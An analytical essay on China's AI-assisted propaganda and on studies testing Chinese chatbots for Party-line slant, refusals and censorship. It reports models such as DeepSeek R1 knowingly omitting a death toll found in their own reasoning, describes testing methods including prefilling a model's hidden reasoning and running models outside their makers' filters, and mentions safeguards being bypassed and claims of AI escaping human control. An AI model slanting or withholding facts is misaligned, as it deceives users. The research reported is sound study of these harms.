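More than 100 local centres need a lot of foreign-language material, and Chinese companies now sell them AI tools to make it. China Media Project tried out one of these companies, Zhongke Wenge, apparently in early 2024. Alex Colville, a researcher there, wrote the article about it, which does not carry Bandurski's name. The company says it provides long-term services to the Central Propaganda Department, the Ministry of Public Security, CCTV and Xinhua. It makes content, monitors media in 42 languages, warns clients about shifts in opinion on China and recommends how to respond.

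CMP asked the platform, in Chinese, for an English video script about Chongqing's electric cars that would impress Americans. It returned a full script with suggested camera shots. The platform also has AI presenters that read out the user's text, with a choice of voices and gestures, and CMP used it to make a video in under 15 minutes. Chongqing's communication centre is a client, and its AI presenters host anti-American explainer videos on an app with over 100,000 downloads.

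Colville found the presenters unsettling and thought the tools would increase the quantity of propaganda more than its appeal. His criticism of the quality is probably out of date. He was also worried because any WeChat user could make these videos for free and they had no markers to show where they came from. That concern remains more relevant. Before Taiwan's election in January 2024, investigators found at least 100 YouTube videos with AI-generated content promoting a book of disinformation about the island's president, Tsai Ing-wen. The investigators did not link the videos to Zhongke Wenge.

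Bandurski wrote about AI-made propaganda in Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026). It describes a forum in Zhengzhou in March 2026, co-organised by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), on using AI to produce "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content that shows it in a good light. Foreign influencers talked about the authentic China, and robots shared the stage with dancing children. The next day, a People's Daily Online commentary suggested that AI could add "warmth" to such content and reported that AI was already being used in planning, newsgathering, editing and distribution.

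The lack of any worry about AI at the Zhengzhou conference bothered Bandurski. Journalists elsewhere argue about whether AI will make them lose the public's trust, but speakers there discussed empathy as a production technique. He acknowledges that Chinese journalists may be having the same arguments in private. A conference is also a poor guide to what newsrooms do every day, since people go to conferences to show off their work. Lingua Sinica has since begun logging China's AI cooperation deals and forums alongside its media events.

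### Orders, slant and caution

Public opinion guidance differs from ordinary government publicity and newspaper bias because the Party can compel every outlet at once. The Beijing News faced closure over a single editorial. The requirement to promote official policy and help people understand it could apply to most ministries' press offices. But when a public relations firm pitches a story or a proprietor buries one, rival papers remain free to print the opposite.

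By this test, external propaganda is weaker than guidance at home, because a communication centre in Yunnan can't give orders to an editor in Jakarta. It has to persuade or pay the editor, as a public relations firm does.

The concept of guidance can also explain too much. After the Oriental Star sank, the Chongqing Evening News ran a striking front page with the ship's name drifting under dark water. Bandurski wondered whether the editors were being quietly defiant or whether officials had allowed them more room, and the concept is compatible with either explanation.

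Other scholars put more weight on the room for criticism. Maria Repnikova, whom Bandurski and Fang quote with approval, calls the relationship between officials and journalists "guarded improvisation": officials cautiously accept critical reporting as feedback, and journalists present it as help for the central government. The Wilson Center essay *Plus ça change?*, based on fieldwork in China between 1998 and 2016, argues that the limits of permitted discussion have steadily widened since 1989, except on core subjects such as Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen. Hassid (2015), in *China's Responsiveness to Internet Opinion*, found that the government responds quickly to public anger over misdeeds exposed online. According to *China's "Fifty-Cent Army"*, the state tolerates a good deal of political criticism online, and the limit of what it will tolerate is often unclear.

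Much of this evidence predates Xi's rule or comes from its first few years, so it doesn't refute Bandurski's account of what followed. But he and Fang also found critical reporting that survived. In 2016 Pengpai, a state-backed news site in Shanghai, exposed the illegal sale of $88 million worth of unrefrigerated vaccines, and the propaganda department then forbade other outlets to rerun the story. In 2020, when censors deleted a magazine interview with Ai Fen, a Wuhan doctor whom the authorities had silenced over the coronavirus, readers reposted it in emoticons, Korean and telegraph code.

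Outsiders often cannot tell whether an editor had an order or was just being careful. Even at Southern Weekly, the most exposed case, an unnamed official told a Singapore newspaper that Tuo had been away from Guangdong and that his department had nothing to do with the changes. Bandurski asked who, in that case, had made the decision. Political scientist Ming Wan said in PBS's *What Spurred Crackdowns on Chinese Press and Internet Media* that nobody knew whether the official responsible had instructions or was reading the political mood.

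Waight, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping*, matched leaked propaganda directives to millions of newspaper articles to find "scripted propaganda", meaning government-written articles that newspapers must reprint with light changes. According to SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, a Stanford summary of the study, scripted propaganda rose from 7 percent of front-page articles in 2012 to 20 percent in 2021, and papers increasingly copied the scripts word for word. This strongly supports Bandurski's claim that the Party supplies news as well as suppressing it. Orders to keep quiet are harder to detect than orders to print, and the method can't find stories that a nervous editor never assigned.

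Some of the same researchers have since reported, in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), that government control of the media already affects chatbots' answers, because their models are trained on what those media publish.

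## Testing Chinese chatbots for the Party's line

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for R1, a cheap model that rivalled the best American chatbots. When journalists asked it about the Tiananmen massacre, Tibet and Taiwan, it tended to change the subject. Many software developers thought this was easy to fix. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own machine, away from the company's filters. Programmers soon posted "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. One Silicon Valley chief executive dismissed what was left as "half-baked PRC censorship".

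Alex Colville, the CMP researcher who had tried out the AI presenters, thought these people were testing for the wrong thing, because an uncensored model could still guide opinion through the facts it included and the order it put them in. He tested for this in "DeepSeeking Truth", which CMP published in February 2025.

### The earthquake question

The Wenchuan earthquake of May 2008 buried thousands of children in badly built schools, which Chinese people call "tofu-dreg schoolhouses". Some of these schools collapsed in towns where older buildings stayed standing. Chinese reporters ignored an early order not to cover the earthquake and interviewed parents digging through the rubble. Within days the Party had regained control of the coverage. News reports switched to describing heroic rescues by officials and soldiers, censors suppressed talk of a "man-made disaster", and propaganda officials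 told the media not to "look back" at the causes.

Colville asked R1, in Chinese, how many schoolchildren had died in the tofu-dreg schoolhouses. The answer praised the government's quick rescue work, mentioned its "deep sorrow" and ended with China's progress in preventing disasters. It gave no number but said that officials had compiled the statistics with "scientific rigor" and that people could find them through official channels. The answer closely resembled the official coverage of 2008.

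R1 also displays the reasoning text it generates before it answers. That text included the official estimate of about 5,000 deaths and a note that international groups put the figure much higher. It then ruled out unverified information and anything that might provoke "negative comments about the government". R1's answer omitted the estimate, which a simple test for refusals would have missed.

In English, R1 cited Western sources on the earthquake and addressed criticism of the government. But Colville found slanted answers in English too. He asked an "uncensored" version how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese. It answered 50 to 60 percent, then cast doubt on how pollsters had arrived at that figure. As a control, he asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, and it gave only a percentage.

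The control was a good idea, but this kind of research needs more of them, because one question about Scotland can't show how the model treats other disputed identities. The article also relies on a handful of questions, and the version Colville ran on his own computer was smaller than the one in DeepSeek's app.

### What the rules require

CMP expanded the argument in *Guided Intelligence*, a 2026 report paid for by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns. Bandurski is one of its four authors, with Colville, Yang Mengli and Jordyn Haime. The report argues that Chinese rules make companies build political conformity into their models. It says this conformity survives when the models leave China and when other developers build on them, so people abroad may get the Party's views without knowing it.

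Ideological alignment, the first step, is the best documented. It means training or filtering a model so that its answers agree with an official political line, and Chinese regulations openly require it. The CAC's Interim Measures of 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the image of the state. Training data and answers must also be "accurate", which in practice seems to mean agreeing with official sources.

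A company must register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the public. It submits its rules for vetting training data, a list of test questions and at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that make the model cut an answer short. The keyword figure comes from a registration guide on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. CAC staff reportedly also run their own tests. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies.

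In May 2025 a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published 31 criteria for what AI models may produce, and its sample test questions show its concerns. One asks how to use social media to promote democracy in Taiwan. Another, about artists who blur moral boundaries, is listed under "terrorism and extremism". The only question on biological weapons is about accusing a country, without evidence, of developing them. Chinese companies almost certainly run other safety tests too, and the CAC's own criteria are not public.

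The regulator also checks companies after registration. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 paper in the journal PNAS Nexus, Pan and Xu cite the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign. According to the CAC, the company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable" data sources, and other firms improved their blocking of politically sensitive material.

### Qwen and Kimi away from home

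To find out how far the conformity extends, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies in several languages. Some were original Chinese models and others were derivatives, which developers make by further training or adapting someone else's model. The team ran most of them on its own computers or through outside hosting companies to avoid the filters on the makers' websites. It opened a new chat for each question and asked it three times if there was reasonable doubt about the first answer.

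Three tries are not many for systems whose answers vary so much. DeepSeek usually gave the official line on sensitive questions but occasionally gave a full answer, and how often it did so differed among companies hosting the same model. The study, which its authors call qualitative, can show that slanted answers occur but not how often.

They sorted the slanted answers into two kinds. Hard propaganda is a short, blunt statement of the official position, often with a slogan, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China "since ancient times". Soft propaganda looks like a normal chatbot answer. It might list China's achievements under several headings and put all the criticism under one, followed by Beijing's reply. Or it might treat the criticism as a matter of Western values.

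Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at first seemed almost free of either. It discussed Tiananmen in several languages, but it followed the Party line on religious freedom and human rights in Tibet. The newer Qwen3 was more heavily guided. In English it refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, and it called accusations of abuses in Xinjiang "an outright lie by people with bad intentions".

Yet when the team asked Qwen3 about Xinjiang in Thai and Hindi, it cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. This doesn't fit well with a careful plan to persuade foreigners in their own languages. Alibaba may have done more political tuning in English, the language most foreign users share, or the difference may be an accident of the training data. The tests don't show which explanation is right.

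Colville and colleagues also tried to find out what Qwen3's makers had taught it. They wrote the start of the model's hidden reasoning for it, using a sentence about needing to remember what its training had taught it about China, followed by the first number of a list. The model completed the list with rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive". The researchers treat these rules as a glimpse of real instructions.

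This is the weakest evidence in the report. A language model continues the text it is given, so it might well invent such rules even if it had never had any. One of the five rules was to answer in English, which looks more like improvisation than Alibaba's policy on China. Repeating the test with "France" in place of "China" in the opening would have been a useful check, but no such test is reported. The slanted answers are better evidence, as is R1's reasoning about Wenchuan, which Colville didn't write for it.

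The team tested two versions of Kimi-K2-Thinking, a model made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. The version on Hugging Face, without internet access, kept close to the official line on Xinjiang, religion and Taiwan's democracy. The version on Moonshot's international website gave balanced answers to some of the same questions, using material from Human Rights Watch and an Australian think tank. On other questions it began to answer from international sources, then stopped and refused.

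The authors think web access probably explains the difference, because the online model can use sources outside its training data. If so, good sources can partly override the guidance in a model's parameters. A developer who connects Kimi to other sources may get different results, but one who uses Moonshot's own service probably gets its filter too.

They also found what they consider soft propaganda in the online version. When asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it listed a "South Xinjiang Study Tour", run by two Chinese universities, first in all six tries. One of them, Beijing Normal University, has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity, but the authors found no definite link between the other university and the Xinjiang government. The recommendations may have been steered, but the six identical results don't show who steered them, because a chatbot that searches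 the web may recommend whatever ranks highest.

### Models built on other models

The report also covers companies outside China that built on Chinese models. Abeja, a Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, built a model on Qwen2.5 with a grant from Japan's economy ministry. When asked in Japanese about Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. In one answer it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud, "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". It acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when a question used only the Japanese name, but answered that they had been Chinese territory since ancient times when the question added the Chinese name, Diaoyu.

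NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on a DeepSeek model, and DeepSeek's staff helped build the chatbot. When testers asked in English about Taiwan's history as "its own country", NurAI gave balanced information. When they accidentally typed "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Colville and colleagues think typos can make an adapted model revert to its original training. That is plausible, but confirming it would require repeating the question many times with and without the apostrophe.

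Some of NurAI's slant served Malaysian purposes. When the testers asked in English and Malay how a member of the LGBT community could protect their rights, it recommended gradual repentance. In Malay, it defended Beijing's position on Taiwan from an "Islamic perspective". A university in the United Arab Emirates had built another model on Qwen2.5. In English, that model described Emirati abuses in Yemeni prisons, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Governments and companies can evidently add their own guidance to a Chinese model, and could do the same with an American one.

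None of the ten companies' models was free of Chinese guidance. This result is striking, but one slanted answer in one language is enough for a model to fail. The team also found that several models gave out dangerous information when users got around their safeguards, and did so more readily in English than in Chinese.

The number of people abroad who see these answers is much less certain. Qwen models were the base for 39 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025. Developers downloaded one version of Qwen2.5 more than 9.5 million times in October and November 2025. Many open-weight licences don't require a company to tell its customers which model it started from. China also promotes its models through governments, and its planning agency signed AI cooperation agreements with at least eight countries in 2025.

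But downloads don't measure how often people ask the models about subjects such as Xinjiang. Abeja wants its models to work offline in factories and offices, and another developer used Qwen for a Brazilian legal research service. People who use these products may never ask about Chinese politics. Colville and colleagues admit that nobody knows how people react to a mixture of facts and propaganda, and that some may reject both.

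### Regulation or training data

Pan and Xu made a larger and stricter comparison, but of a narrower kind of control. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones from 2023 and 2025. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

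When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models in that comparison. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

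Refusals are easy to count, but this method mostly misses soft propaganda, because an answer can be long, accurate in its main facts and still slanted. Pan and Xu did find some related behaviour. When asked about internet censorship, one model left out the blocking system and described how the government manages the web "in accordance with the law".

They also tested other explanations. One was that Chinese models avoid politics because decades of censorship have removed it from the Chinese text they learn from. If so, models should refuse far more questions in Chinese than in English, and American models, which also learn from Chinese text, should show the same effect. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology can't be the whole reason, because the gap between Chinese and American models shrank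 on 30 less sensitive questions.

ChatGLM, the most open of the Chinese models, came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, although ChatGLM also has academic origins. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't prove cause and effect.

The influence of state media through training data, the subject of the 2026 Nature study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, also reaches American models and requires no order from a regulator. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. It also reported a finding by Meta's Oversight Board that leading American models were more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticise governments that restrict political speech. A 2025 paper, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used a program that recognises sanitised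 Chinese text and found evidence of censorship bias in every model it covered.

This complicates the case in *Guided Intelligence*. A slanted answer from Qwen might come from Alibaba's compliance with the rules, from state media in its training data, or from both. *Guided Intelligence* quotes DeepSeek's refusal to help organise anonymous protests across borders and attributes it to China's policy of non-interference. But DeepSeek mentioned local laws and people's safety and offered to discuss peaceful advocacy instead, and a cautious American chatbot could easily have given the same answer. Asking American models the same political questions would have made the report considerably stronger.

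### Telling users what they are using

Colville and colleagues' main recommendation is that the European Union should make companies disclose which model an AI product is built on. The EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and puts much less emphasis on which AI it is. It places heavier duties on "providers", who develop a model, than on "deployers", who only offer it to the public. A deployer that substantially retrains a model becomes a provider, which gives companies a reason to leave a Chinese model and its guidance unchanged.

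Disclosure is a sensible proposal and would be easy for a company that knows which model it is using. In the authors' example, however, a developer outside the EU adapts DeepSeek and releases it under a new name, and a European company downloads the result, perhaps without knowing where the model came from. The rule would need to cover the original developer, or websites such as Hugging Face. A label also would not show users which answers to distrust, and the Nature study suggests that an American label does not guarantee trustworthy answers.

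The authors also want Hugging Face and similar sites to restrict old models with poor safety records, or at least put warnings on them. They ask the EU to teach people how Chinese propaganda works and to fund research into retraining, since none of the "de-censored" models they tested had lost all its guidance.

Another recommendation is for AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Colville and colleagues accuse the field of concentrating on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and playing down political risks to maintain dialogue with China. They are right that early tests of DeepSeek were too narrow. But they don't measure how much research the field does on propaganda, and researchers can discuss superintelligence with Chinese scientists without ignoring political risks. One of the think tanks they name, the Institute for AI Policy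 and Strategy, co-produced the critical assessment of China's safety work that they rely on.

### Is the talk of catastrophe for foreigners?

That assessment found that Beijing puts the safety of the most advanced AI behind development and economic growth. Colville and colleagues go further and think officials probably chose the phrase "catastrophic risks" for foreign readers. It appeared in 2025 in the CAC's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which they believe was the first Chinese government document to mention such risks. An expert opinion published with the framework mentioned gaining international trust so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. The English version also left out the Chinese version's reference to "ideological security". Colville and colleagues accept that leading Chinese scientists take the dangers of superintelligence seriously.

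An essay from November 2026 is hard to explain this way. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), written in Chinese for the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan writes, AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, Qiushi's website repeated the warning in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

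*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down. Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of these risks.

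So by late 2026 the Party was printing such warnings for its own members, which means they can no longer be explained as meant only for foreigners. The CAC may still have had foreigners in mind in 2025, and one phrase can serve both purposes. The Qiushi essay also has diplomatic aims. It promotes Xi's proposals and a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, and it attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. It calls for AI to remain under human control, but suggests that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.
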